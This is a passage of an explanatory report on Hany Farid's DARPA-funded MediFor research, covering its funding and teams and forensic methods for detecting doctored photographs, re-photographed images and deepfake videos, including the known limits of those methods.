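# Hany Farid's part in DARPA's Media Forensics (MediFor) program

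## What DARPA asked for and what Farid was funded to do

Media Forensics (MediFor) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Defense Department. The program ran from 2016 to 2020 and aimed to develop software that automatically judges whether a photograph or video is authentic. Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College, was one of its "performers", DARPA's term for the researchers and teams it funds.

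Farid's field is digital forensics, and he looks for evidence in digital files that somebody has tampered with a picture. He earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997, spent two years at MIT and joined Dartmouth in 1999. He moved to the University of California, Berkeley, on July 1, 2019, according to the CV he gave Congress that year, so most of MediFor fell in his Dartmouth years. He returned to Dartmouth in 2026, according to its faculty profile, *Hany Farid*.

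By 2016 researchers had been working on detecting doctored images for more than a decade, and Farid had developed some of the early methods. A typical one relies on how cameras record color. Most digital cameras record only red, green or blue light at each point of the sensor and calculate the two missing colors from the neighboring points. That calculation leaves a faint, regular pattern across the whole picture, and editing disturbs it. In 2005 Popescu and Farid published one of the first methods for detecting this disturbance (Verdoliva 2020, *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*).

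A test like that answers one narrow question about one picture, and an expert still had to choose the tests and interpret the results. Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015) reports that DARPA called the work "more art than science" because analysts had few commercial tools and relied on their own experience. The same article describes a missile-test photograph that Iran released in 2008, which ran on the front pages of American newspapers before anyone established that it was fake. Edward Delp, an engineer at Purdue University who led one of the MediFor teams, said in Purdue's *System might detect doctored images and videos for the military* (2016) that many existing tools were also too slow to run on the tens of millions of images online.

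### The task

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Media Forensics (MediFor)*, on September 29, 2015, and gave applicants until November 24. David Doermann managed the program, and Matt Turek later took over. In the call, DARPA complained that existing tools were fragile, did not scale and covered only some aspects of authentication. It wanted a single platform that would automatically detect manipulations, detail how they were made, and reason about the overall integrity of the image or video, so that an analyst could decide whether to rely on it.

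*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes MediFor's goal as quantitative measures of integrity that could be used at scale. An analyst who cannot inspect a million pictures could start with the thousand that score lowest. In GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, Turek compared such tools to spam filters and added that technical tools would not solve the whole problem.

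The comparison to spam filters is fair, and it extends to their mistakes, since they also catch legitimate mail. A detector's false alarm rate is the share of authentic items it wrongly labels fake. At a rate of 1 percent, it would wrongly flag ten thousand of every million authentic photographs, and if forgeries are rare, these errors could easily outnumber the forgeries it catches. Its scores would still be useful for ranking images, provided that somebody examines the highest-ranked ones.

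### Three kinds of integrity

MediFor sorted the possible tests into three kinds, which Turek explained in GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*. For example, suppose a picture appears online, captioned as showing a patrol boat entering a harbor on the afternoon of March 3. A forger cut the boat out of another photograph and pasted it into a real view of the harbor.

Digital integrity means that the pixels are consistent. If the boat came from a different model of camera, the color pattern described above will not match between the hull and the water around it. Physical integrity means that the scene obeys the laws of physics. Turek gave the example of a boat at speed, which should leave a wake of the right shape. The forger may have left flat water behind the stern, or a shadow that points the wrong way.

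Semantic integrity tests compare an image with outside knowledge. Turek described the question as whether "a hypothesis about a visual asset" is disputable, and here the hypothesis is the caption. Weather records might show heavy rain over that harbor on March 3 while the photograph shows a dry, bright quay. A search might turn up the same boat, at the same angle, in an older picture of another port. These checks can also catch a lie that involves no editing, such as a genuine 2012 photograph of the harbor posted with a false date, which would pass the digital and physical tests.

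MediFor researchers built a tool for the weather check. They took images with reliable metadata, looked up the weather for each, and trained a neural network to estimate properties such as temperature and humidity from the pixels alone. An analyst could then compare the estimate for a new image with weather records for the time and place stated in its caption.

Turek argued for using all three because a forger who repairs the pixels still has to get the physics right and make the picture consistent with everything else that is known. The argument is sensible, but it assumes that the tests at each level are about equally good, and they were not. Verdoliva judged in 2020 that sophisticated forgeries were getting better at avoiding physical mistakes, and that tests of digital integrity were far more widespread.

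The work was divided between detection and fusion algorithms. A detection algorithm looks for one sort of trace and gives the item a score, and a fusion algorithm combines many detectors' scores for the same item into one. NYU Tandon's *Does My Eye Deceive Me?* gives the example of a person removed from a group photo. The forger has to make many small adjustments to hide the removal, and a detector built for simple replacements may miss them all, but several tools together may catch some of them.

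A detector from the team that Farid belonged to shows why fusion was necessary. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, studied pictures from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The image-making network builds up a large picture from a small grid of numbers, and to enlarge the grid it in effect inserts zeros between neighboring values and then smooths the result. Take a row of N values whose frequency spectrum is X(k). Once the zeros are in, the row has 2N values, and its spectrum X′ is

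X′(k) = X(k) for k from 0 to N−1, and X′(k) = X(k−N) for k from N to 2N−1.

The original spectrum appears twice. Smoothing should remove the second copy, but traces often survive, and a classifier can learn to detect them.

The classifier worked well on the fakes it was built for. After training only on real and fake pictures of horses, it averaged 92.9 percent accuracy across fourteen categories of image, compared with 81.2 percent for a classifier given the raw pixels. When the researchers compressed the fake images as JPEGs, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about the same as guessing. Forensics researchers call this laundering, which means resizing, recompressing or otherwise reworking a file in a way that can erase the traces a detector needs. Training on compressed images raised accuracy to 89.3 percent. Against a generator with a very different design, the classifier was again close to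 guessing, at 50.3 percent. A fusion algorithm that includes such a detector therefore needs a way to determine when its output should be disregarded.

### The teams

DARPA had other organizations test the performers' work. DARPA administered the program, the Air Force Research Laboratory handled the contracts, a separate group of companies and universities produced the test data, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed and ran the evaluations, according to a 2017 NIST briefing. One member of the data group, the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), says it photographed many scenes with as many devices as it could, so that the true origin of each picture was certain, and then made manipulated versions. NIST also wrote the scoring software (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, *2018 MediFor Challenge*). Performers' published papers are weaker evidence in this respect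 because the researchers choose their own test data.

A contract number connects Farid to MediFor. *Detecting Deep Fake Videos From Phoneme Viseme Mismatches* (Agarwal, Farid and colleagues, 2020) presented a way to spot certain deepfakes, which are images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen. Its acknowledgements list DARPA among the funders and cite contract FA8750-16-C-0166, but do not mention MediFor. Siwei Lyu, who had been publishing with Farid since 2002, had to declare related federal funding when he was a witness before a House subcommittee in September 2019. His *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (Lyu, 2019) lists the same contract number as work for MediFor, with $426,000 for 2016 to 2020.

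The lead institution was Kitware, a company in Clifton Park, New York. The Air Force Research Laboratory's award notice, *Alteration Detection and Provenance Tracking (In Visual Imagery, Scenes, Media) (ADAPT(IVISM))* (2016), records that Kitware won the $6,252,291 contract on June 3, 2016. Kitware's account of an August 2017 talk by Anthony Hoogs, its senior director of computer vision, lists Columbia, Dartmouth, Albany and Berkeley as members of its MediFor team. By then the team had detectors for cropped images, missing video frames and "rebroadcast", in which someone photographs a screen or print to pass off the picture as new. The team was still planning checks on shadows and metadata.

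Acknowledgements in other papers supply some of the names. Shih-Fu Chang's group at Columbia cited the contract in the GAN work above, and Li and Lyu at Albany cited it in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts* (2018). The Berkeley investigator was probably Alexei Efros. Berkeley was on Kitware's team, and his group there produced *Fighting Fake News* (Huh, Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2018). That paper acknowledges support from MediFor and advice from Farid and Shruti Agarwal, but it gives no contract number.

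That paper also suggests how far a good laboratory method could be from DARPA's platform. The group trained a network, without using any doctored images, to judge whether two patches of a picture share the same camera metadata. The method located pasted-in regions with a score of 0.91 out of 1 on one standard collection. It scored only 0.20 on another, where the insertions were very small and many were copied from elsewhere in the same photograph. A full analysis took about 16 seconds per image, so one machine would need around six months to process a million pictures.

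### The money

It is less clear how much of the contract went to Farid. Farid's CV for Congress lists, under 2016, a $929,000 DARPA award called "Photons, Pixels, Photoshop and the Internet", with Farid as co-principal investigator. It is the only DARPA entry in the funding section, and the year and role both fit a Dartmouth share of the Kitware contract. But the CV gives no contract number and the Air Force's notice lists no subcontractors, so the link is an inference. If it is right, the award was about 15 percent of the contract's value at signing and roughly twice Lyu's part. Because Farid was a co-principal investigator, the money may also have covered colleagues.

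Either way, it was the largest federal award on a list that goes back to 2000, when the National Institute of Justice gave Farid $250,000 for "Detecting Digital Tampering". The list also includes forensics grants from the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security.

Some press reports make the whole program look smaller than this one contract. Route Fifty's *DARPA targets doctored images* mistakenly called MediFor a "four-year, $4.4 million" initiative. The $4.4 million was the grant to the team led by Purdue University, which described the team as one of several. Defense One's *Image analysis research targets photo fakery* (2016) gave the same figure for a "project", which is correct for the Purdue team but easy to misread as the budget for the whole program. NYU Tandon reported that the Purdue grant and a second grant, for a team with the research center SRI International, totaled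 $10.4 million, so the second was about $6 million.

| Team | Members | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue (lead) | Notre Dame, New York University, Southern California, Siena, Politecnico di Milano, Campinas | $4.4 million over four years |
| SRI International, New York University, Oregon State | as listed | about $6 million over four years, by subtraction |
| Kitware (lead) | Columbia, Dartmouth, Albany, Berkeley | $6.25 million at signing |

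These three alone add up to nearly $17 million, before the cost of the test data and of NIST's evaluations.

Farid had other funders in the MediFor years. His CV lists $124,000 from the National Institute of Justice in 2016, $50,000 from Google in 2019 for work on AI-generated video, and $1.2 million from Facebook in 2019 for "Multimedia Tamper Detection". The Facebook award was larger than DARPA's. The 2020 deepfake paper credits Facebook, Google and DARPA together, without specifying which work each funded. An acknowledgement of the DARPA contract is therefore good evidence that DARPA helped fund a paper, but it does not establish that DARPA asked for the method or paid for all of the work.

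## Checking a still photograph: compression traces, re-photographed images and shadows

In 2018 Farid's group at Dartmouth produced two papers on still photographs that cite the Kitware contract. One explains a faint flaw that many cameras leave in the files they save. The other deals with forgers who photograph the finished fake to hide signs of editing. Both papers belong to what DARPA called digital integrity. Farid also brought in physical tests, based on shadows and reflections, that predate MediFor.

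An examiner would probably look for compression traces first, then signs that the image was re-photographed, and then check the shadows, because software can check a file in seconds, but someone has to draw lines on the picture to check shadows.

### JPEG dimples

Most cameras save photographs in the JPEG format, which keeps files small by discarding detail the eye is unlikely to miss. The software cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from plain gray to a fine checkerboard. A calculation called the discrete cosine transform (DCT) gives the amount of each pattern, known as its coefficient. To save space, the software divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.

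Suppose a coefficient is 37 and the step is 10, so the division gives 3.7. Software that rounds to the nearest whole number stores 4, which becomes 40 when somebody opens the picture. Software that always rounds down stores 3, which becomes 30. Nobody would notice one such error, but across many coefficients, rounding to the nearest number makes some too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel, while always rounding down makes them all too low.

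Agarwal and Farid (2018), in *A JPEG Corner Artifact from Directed Rounding of DCT Coefficients*, worked out what this does to the picture. Their example has six values, 1.2, 2.8, 7.1, 3.3, 6.7 and 8.9, and a step of 1. Rounding to the nearest number gives 1, 3, 7, 3, 7 and 9, with an average error of zero. Rounding down gives 1, 2, 7, 3, 6 and 8, which is too low by 0.5 on average. To a first approximation, then, rounding down subtracts the same amount α from every coefficient in the list s:

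s_down ≈ s − α·**1**

Here **1** is a list of ones. The inverse transform D⁻¹ turns coefficients back into pixels, and because it is linear, it can act on the two terms separately:

D⁻¹(s_down) ≈ D⁻¹(s) − α·D⁻¹(**1**) = D⁻¹(s) − α·δ

The symbol δ stands for an impulse, a signal that is zero everywhere except at its first position. The impulse arises because all the patterns are bright in the top-left corner of the block, so equal amounts of them add up there. Elsewhere, the bright parts of some patterns largely cancel the dark parts of others. This makes the top-left pixel of every block slightly dark, or slightly light if the camera always rounds up. Agarwal and Farid call these pixels "dimples".

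Dimples are hard to see in an ordinary photograph. To measure them, the researchers divided the picture into 32-by-32-pixel squares and averaged the squares, which blurs out the scene but preserves a mark that repeats every eight pixels. They compared the average with a template of the expected pattern and counted a score above 15 as a detection.

They ran this on about 40,000 unmodified photographs from Flickr. At each camera's highest resolution, 61 percent of 1,017 models left dimples. Every Sony model left them, as did 91 percent of Apple's and 89 percent of Nikon's, but only about a quarter of Canon's and almost none of Kodak's. The dimples from those Canon models were weak, with an average score of 18.

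The pair had already proposed dimples as a forensic test in a 2017 workshop paper, *Photo Forensics from JPEG Dimples*. If a forger pastes a boat into a harbor photograph from a Sony camera, the water has a dimple every eight pixels, but the boat may come from a camera that leaves none. Even if the boat has dimples, a forger who places it without regard to the grid has a 1 in 64 chance of lining them up with the harbor's. An examiner who measures the pattern region by region could then find a boat-shaped gap, if the boat covers enough blocks to average. The Berkeley group on Kitware's team took particular inspiration from this work for its own method of comparing patches.

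A photograph with no dimples anywhere proves nothing, because about four in ten camera models never leave them. Recompression can also erase the pattern. Most coefficients in a photograph are close to zero. With a step of 10, a camera that always rounds down turns a coefficient of −3 into −10. If somebody saves the picture again with a step of 30 and ordinary rounding, the −10 becomes 0, which removes the shift that helped make the dimple.

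A forger could also remove the pattern deliberately. Agarwal and Farid regarded dimples partly as a blemish and designed a simple filter to remove them. The filter raised the share of 4,000 test images scoring below the detection threshold from 0.9 percent to 95.6 percent, and the typical change to a pixel was less than one brightness level out of 255.

### Photographing the fake

A forger can defeat the dimple test without any mathematics by rebroadcasting the fake, which means photographing it from a screen or print. The new file comes from a camera, so its metadata, thumbnail and compression all look original. The camera also applies one unbroken dimple pattern to the whole image, including anything pasted in. Scanning a print or taking a screenshot also counts as rebroadcasting, but the forger then has to supply the file details that a camera would have written.

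The first paper on the subject from Farid's group, in 2018, covered all four routes, which required a varied collection of examples. In *Rebroadcast Attacks*, the follow-up that cites the DARPA contract, Fan, Agarwal and Farid describe that collection as 14,500 original photographs from 1,294 cameras and 14,500 rebroadcast ones involving 234 displays, 173 scanners, 282 printers and 180 recapturing cameras. The variety matters because a network trained on only a few screens might learn the quirks of those screens.

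The detector is a convolutional neural network, which picks out small local patterns. Its input is the red channel of a 64-by-64-pixel block. The first layer uses fixed filters that subtract blurred versions of the block, leaving the fine texture where traces of a screen or print are likely to be. The network clearly outperformed three older methods that used hand-chosen features. On test images not used in training, it classified 98.61 percent of blocks correctly, with about equal accuracy on originals and rebroadcasts.

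That score is very good, but it applies to individual blocks. A 12-megapixel photograph contains about 2,900 blocks, so at this error rate the detector would wrongly flag around 40 in a typical authentic picture. An examiner therefore needs a rule for turning the block results into a verdict on the whole image. The researchers also divided the images between training and testing at random, so most devices in the test set had probably also appeared in training. The test did not measure how well the detector performs with an unfamiliar printer or screen.

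Fan and colleagues then tested the detector against a forger assumed to know everything about it and to be able to use its responses to decide how to adjust the pixels. The share of rebroadcast blocks that the detector caught fell from 98.54 percent to 0.005 percent. The adjustments changed a typical pixel by only about one brightness level out of 255.

The researchers tried the obvious defense, which is to train a new detector on the altered blocks as well, for six rounds. Each new detector caught more than 97 percent of everything it had trained on, including the earlier attacks, but failed against the next attack. Encouragingly, the second through fifth detectors still caught most of the blocks that the forger had adjusted to beat the sixth.

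So the researchers required the forger to beat all the detectors at once. By the third round this took changes of around ten brightness levels per pixel, which a viewer would presumably notice, and the defender seemed to be winning. Then they gave the forger a slower, more careful procedure, and the forger won again with changes of two levels or less.

This casts some doubt on MediFor's plan to combine many detectors into one score. Adding detectors did make the forger's work harder, but they were all versions of one network, and a patient forger could fool them all. Detectors that look for unrelated traces might be harder to fool. The experiment also favored the forger, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Real forgers may not have a copy of the detector, and nobody had shown that separately altered blocks would fit together into a convincing full-size picture.

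Researchers are still working on how to detect re-photographed images. In *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026), a detector designed to run on phones missed about 2 of 225 such images, and the misses involved high-end OLED screens. Because the test was small, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent, and none of the images were made to fool the detector.

### Shadows and reflections

Farid's interest in physical evidence goes back to the 2004 presidential election, when a fake photograph circulated of the candidate John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda at a protest against the Vietnam War. Someone had combined two separate pictures. According to Longreads, Farid reasoned that people from different photographs should be lit differently. He and James O'Brien published a test for reflections in 2012, and with Eric Kee they published one for shadows in 2013, three years before MediFor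 began.

The shadow test relies on light travelling in straight lines. A point on a shadow, the point on the object that casts it, and the light source all lie on one line, and an ordinary lens keeps that line straight in the picture. An examiner can therefore draw lines from points on a shadow through the matching points on the object. If the scene has a single light source, all these lines must meet at the image of that source, which often lies outside the frame.

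A hypothetical print 10 centimeters high shows three fence posts. Measured in centimeters from the bottom-left corner, the tops of the posts are at (2, 6), (5, 6) and (6, 6), and the tips of their shadows are at (1, 3), (5.5, 3) and (7, 3). The lines drawn from each shadow tip through the top of its post all meet at (4, 12), so the sun is 2 centimeters above the top edge. Two lines are enough to locate the sun, and any further line can be checked against that point. If a forger had pasted in the middle post from another picture, with the tip of its shadow at (4.5, 3), its line would pass through (6, 12), 2 centimeters to the right of the sun.

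In practice shadows have soft edges, and it is often unclear which point on an object cast which point of the shadow. The 2013 method lets the examiner mark a wedge of possible directions instead of an exact line. A program then checks whether any single point lies inside all the wedges. If no point does, the shadows cannot have come from one light. The method does not suit a room with several lamps.

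A similar rule applies to reflections. The lines that join points on an object to their mirror images are parallel in the real world, so in a photograph they converge on a vanishing point. If one object's line misses the point where the others meet, somebody has probably altered the object or its reflection.

Unlike dimples, these tests still work after a picture is resized or recompressed, because neither change moves a shadow relative to the post that casts it. Rebroadcasting does not help the forger much either, because a photograph of a flat screen or print still shows straight lines as straight, and lines that failed to meet before will still fail to meet. However, a person has to choose the points, whereas DARPA wanted an automatic platform.

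In seven online experiments published in 2019, Farid and psychologists at the University of Warwick tested whether people could see that a shadow was wrong without the calculation. Participants looked at computer-generated city streets in which one lamppost had a false shadow or one street sign had a false reflection. A British research council studentship supported the lead researcher, and the paper's funding statement does not mention DARPA.

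| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | Judge whether a shadow fits the scene | 61% correct | 50% |
| 2a | 109 | Rotate a shadow into place | 51% within 10 degrees | – |
| 2b | 102 | Rotate and resize a shadow | 46% within 10 degrees | – |
| 3 | 114 | Pick the correct shadow from 11 versions | 25% correct | 9% |
| 4 | 79 | Judge a reflection, with errors of about 1 degree | 50% correct | 50% |
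| 5 | 97 | The same, with errors of about 3.5 degrees | 73% correct | 50% |
| 6 | 120 | The same, with errors of about 2.4 degrees | 62% correct | 50% |

In the first experiment, participants accepted more than half of the false shadows as genuine. They did better on reflections when the error was larger, although in experiments 5 and 6 the researchers also moved the vanishing point closer to the center of the picture, which may have helped. The task was easier than in ordinary life because participants knew that something might be wrong, knew which lamppost or sign to look at, and had as long as they liked. Each person judged only four pictures, all of them computer graphics, so the exact percentages may not carry over to photographs. Still, forgers presumably miss the same errors, which is one reason to expect them to leave some in their work.

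Farid was still using the same geometry in 2026. That February, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump at first suggested that the missile might not have been American, and Iran released a video as evidence that it was, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. When Farid analyzed video from Iran, he again checked whether the scene fitted the physics of the real world. "3D reconstruction is a huge part of what I do," he says in the Longreads extract.

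AI-made images are harder to check this way than pasted ones. Kupferschmidt (2026), in *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*, reports that sophisticated fakes are making Farid's physical checks harder to rely on. By June Farid was doubting his own abilities, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities*. An image generator usually learns what shadows look like from example pictures and does not calculate the path of the light, so its shadows may not agree exactly. But as generators improve, their errors get smaller, and an examiner cannot detect an error smaller than the uncertainty about where a soft shadow ends. The test has always been better at exposing fakes than at clearing genuine pictures, because lines that miss each other are strong evidence against a picture with one light source, but lines that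 meet show only that this check found nothing wrong.

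## Checking a video of a known person: models of how people move and speak

Most early detectors for deepfake video looked for flaws in the pixels, so laundering could defeat them, as it does many tests for photographs. Makers of deepfakes also corrected flaws once they knew about them. In 2018 Lyu's group at Albany observed that people in early deepfakes blinked at the wrong rate or not at all, because the software had learned from pictures that rarely showed closed eyes. Soon after the group made this public, newer software added blinking.

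Farid's group looked for a sign of forgery that would be harder to correct. A forger can make one person look like another but still needs a source for the movements, and each person moves differently when talking. Shruti Agarwal, Farid's doctoral student, noticed this while watching hours of Barack Obama's weekly addresses. In Neuroscience News' *Researchers use facial quirks to unmask 'deepfakes'*, she explains that whenever Obama said "Hi, everybody," he moved his head up to one side and then pursed his lips.

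### A model of one politician

In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) built a "soft biometric model", a statistical description of how a particular person moves their face and head while speaking. These movements are distinctive but, unlike a fingerprint, probably not unique.

The researchers wanted the model to catch face-swap, puppet-master and lip-sync deepfakes. A face-swap replaces the face in a video with somebody else's, and in a puppet-master fake, a performer in front of a camera controls the target's head and face, so both show an impersonator's expressions. A lip-sync fake alters only the mouth to fit new audio, so the mouth no longer moves together with the rest of the face.

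The model starts with free software called OpenFace2, which tracks the face and estimates the strength of 17 muscle movements in every frame, such as raising the inner brow or pulling up the corners of the lips. The researchers dropped blinking, which did not distinguish people well enough, and kept the other 16. They added four measurements: how far the head nods, how far it tilts sideways, the width of the mouth and the distance between the lips. They left out head turns to the left and right because speakers turn more in front of a crowd than when they talk to one person.

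The next step is to measure how each pair of these 20 measures varies together over ten seconds, or 300 frames. For two measures x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation between two measures runs from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they rise and fall together. Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting President Zelenskyy Against Deep Fakes*, give the example of Obama, who tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. Suppose that over five frames his smile has strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 while his head tilts up by 0, 2, 1, 4 and 3 degrees. The correlation is 0.8. If an impersonator has the same smile but tilts his head up by 3, 1, 2, 4 and 0 degrees, the correlation is −0.3. Twenty measures form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so each clip becomes a list of 190 correlations.

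A classifier called a one-class support vector machine then trains only on the lists from authentic clips of the politician and draws a boundary around those lists. A new clip scores above zero if it falls inside the boundary and below zero if it falls outside. Because the training used only authentic clips, the researchers did not need to guess how future forgers would work. They did not train the classifier to separate Obama from strangers because lip-sync fakes of Obama resemble him far more than they resemble anyone else, so such a classifier would have passed almost all of them. They did use clips of strangers to tune the classifier's two settings.

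### How well the politician models worked

The group built models of Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren from YouTube videos. They kept only the footage in which the politician was speaking, the camera was still and no other face appeared. This left about 27 hours of speech, from 2.2 hours of Warren to 12.5 of Obama. They tested the models on held-out authentic video and on video of 1,004 other people and of comedians who impersonate the five politicians.

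According to Blumenthal (2019) in *Deep Fakes*, the team's University of Southern California (USC) members made deepfakes for the others to detect. For the face-swaps, they put each politician's face on the matching comedian. Only the Obama model was tested on all three kinds of deepfake, with about an hour of lip-sync video and 12 minutes of puppet-master video.

The table gives the results for Obama as an area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen authentic clip scores higher than a randomly chosen fake or impostor clip. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A "segment" is a longer stretch of speech, which the researchers judged by the median score of its clips.

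| Obama compared with | 190 correlations, clips | 190 correlations, segments | Best 29, clips | Best 29, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Comedians | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Face-swaps | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Lip-sync fakes | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Puppet-master fakes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Lip-sync fakes were the hardest to detect because most of the face still moves as Obama moved it. Keeping only the 29 most useful correlations, the best five of which all involve the mouth, largely solved this. But the researchers chose the 29 using a random tenth of the fake and impostor clips, and neighboring clips overlap almost completely, so the lip-sync result for the 29 is probably somewhat inflated.

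An AUC can also overstate how useful a detector would be in practice. With all 190 correlations, a threshold that let through only 1 percent of lip-sync clips accepted just 30 percent of authentic ones, a false alarm rate of 70 percent. For whole segments, that rate fell to 30 percent. A newsroom could not rely on this test for a ten-second clip, but it could reasonably investigate a long speech that scored low.

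Recompressing the videos at much lower quality only slightly lowered the 29-correlation model's scores, which stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 on clips. The researchers also tested a detector that looks for traces in single frames, without retraining it on their fakes. It scored 0.84 on face-swaps, fell to 0.71 after recompression, and did no better than guessing on lip-sync fakes at either quality.

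Clip length mattered more, and a forger who changes one short phrase leaves little for the model to measure. The average AUC was 0.80 for two-second clips, 0.91 for five seconds and 0.96 for ten, with little improvement after that.

The biggest weakness was sensitivity to changes of setting. The Obama model was trained mainly on weekly addresses, and it worked fairly well on other videos in which he spoke to the camera, with an AUC of 0.91. In interviews where he looked at the interviewer, or paused and looked down, the AUC fell to 0.61, close to chance, because he moved differently than in the training video. Adding interviews to the training video raised the AUC to 0.82, still well below the original result. This is a serious limit because a politician's most damaging remarks may well come in an unscripted setting.

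The other four models averaged between 0.92 for Trump and 0.98 for Warren on ten-second clips, but they were tested only on strangers, comedians and face-swaps. The researchers suggested collecting video from more settings, or connecting movements to the words being spoken. Agarwal pursued the second idea without Farid. *Watch Those Words* (Agarwal, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that checks facial movement against particular words and is also meant to catch lookalikes and dubbed audio.

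Blumenthal lists Google, Microsoft and DARPA as funders of the 2019 work but does not name the DARPA program. It was probably MediFor, since a paper on speech that Farid co-wrote that year lists the same three funders and cites the Kitware contract.

### Whose face and whose movements

Building a separate model for every person takes a lot of work, so the group next tried to train one model for everybody. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (Agarwal, El-Gaaly and colleagues, 2020) focuses on face-swaps. In a good face-swap, the face belongs to one person and the movements to another, so the method identifies the person from the face and again from the movements, then checks whether the two results match.

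The program works on four-second clips of 100 frames. An existing face-recognition network represents the face in each frame as 4,096 numbers, which the program averages over the clip. For the movements, another existing network represents the pose and expression in each frame as 256 numbers, and a new network, Behavior-Net, turns the whole sequence into 512 numbers. The researchers trained Behavior-Net on videos of 5,994 people to produce similar numbers for clips of the same person and different numbers for clips of different people. It then also worked on people who weren't in the training videos.

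The method compares both descriptions with a reference collection of authentic clips. It classifies a clip as real if the closest face and the closest movements belong to the same person and the face similarity is at least 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Otherwise, it classifies the clip as fake. One test video put Tom Cruise's face on the comedian Bill Hader, so the face should match Cruise and the movements should match Hader. After the researchers added reference videos of the people involved, the method correctly classified this video and two other face-swaps from the internet as fake.

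They then ran it on five collections of real and fake video:

| Collection | What it contains | Real clips correct | Fake clips correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders | The 2019 politicians and five more | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | YouTube videos, mostly newsreaders and bloggers | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| DeepFake Detection | 28 paid actors, from Google and Jigsaw | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| Facebook challenge preview | 66 volunteers in varied conditions | 93.1% | 71.7% |
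| Celeb-DF | 59 celebrities | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| Average | | 96.5% | 91.8% |

The figure for the preview of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge is low because many of its face-swaps failed, so the person in the finished video still looked like the person in the original. The face and the movements then matched the same person, and the method classified the clip as real. Agarwal and colleagues measured the faces and found that fakes in this collection were on average closer to the original person than to the person they were supposed to show. The opposite was true in the other four collections.

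The method therefore detects impersonation rather than editing in general. Missing a face-swap too crude to mislead anyone about who is speaking may be harmless when the goal is to protect a president. It is still a failure for MediFor, which aimed to detect any manipulation, although pixel tests might catch some of these cases.

The two highest averages, for FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, also need some caution. The researchers lacked enough comparable videos of each person, so they used the first half of a recording as the reference and tested on the second half. The person was in the same room, wearing the same clothes and probably in the same mood. The researchers acknowledged that this was not ideal but thought it made little difference. Behavior-Net's own results give some reason to doubt this, because the same actor's movements matched less well across different settings.

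The method needed much less reference video than the politician models did. With 30 four-second clips per world leader it averaged 92.2 percent accuracy, and with 2,000 it averaged 97.7 percent. Recompression lowered its accuracy by about five points on Celeb-DF and by at most about three on the other datasets. The researchers expected it to work on puppet-master fakes, which they did not test, and to perform poorly on lip-sync fakes, where almost everything except the mouth still belongs to the right person.

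According to the acknowledgement, which cites the Kitware contract, DARPA and Facebook each partly supported Farid's group but did not collaborate with each other. Two of the four authors worked at Facebook.

### Mouth shapes and synthetic voices

To detect lip-sync fakes, the group relied on the fact that nobody except a ventriloquist can say M, B or P without closing their lips. *Detecting Deep Fake Videos From Phoneme Viseme Mismatches*, the 2020 paper funded by DARPA, Facebook and Google, describes how to check for this. Software transcribes the speech, a person corrects the transcript, and another program finds when each M, B and P occurs. The examiner then checks whether the lips close in any of six frames around the start of the sound.

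In authentic videos, the lips closed for 99.7 percent of 1,582 such sounds. In fakes that fitted Obama's mouth to new audio, they closed for 76.8 percent. They closed for only 18.7 percent in longer passages made by a program that edits speech from typed text. With 30 seconds of video, manual checking caught nearly all the fakes from these programs and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the originals.

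Four lip-sync fakes from the internet were harder to detect. At first only 45.5 percent of the sounds matched, but much of the mismatch came from audio that was slightly out of sync with the picture, which can happen in any genuine video. After the researchers aligned the audio, 90.9 percent matched, leaving about one error every 20 seconds, so a short fake of that quality could easily contain no errors.

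The group also automated the mouth check. One version measures brightness down the middle of the mouth, where open lips show the teeth and the dark space behind them. It worked almost as well as a person. When the researchers halved the video's resolution and enlarged it again, however, its accuracy in telling open mouths from closed ones dropped to about 84 percent. A person could still see the gap between the lips in some of these blurred frames.

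The voice may be fake as well. AlBadawy, Lyu and Farid (2019), in *Detecting AI-Synthesized Speech Using Bispectral Analysis*, looked for a trace in the sound itself. Any recording is a mixture of frequencies, each with a strength and a phase, which describes where its wave is in its cycle. An ordinary spectrum gives the strength of each frequency separately. The bispectrum tests whether three of them are linked:

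B(ω₁, ω₂) = Y(ω₁) · Y(ω₂) · Y*(ω₁ + ω₂)

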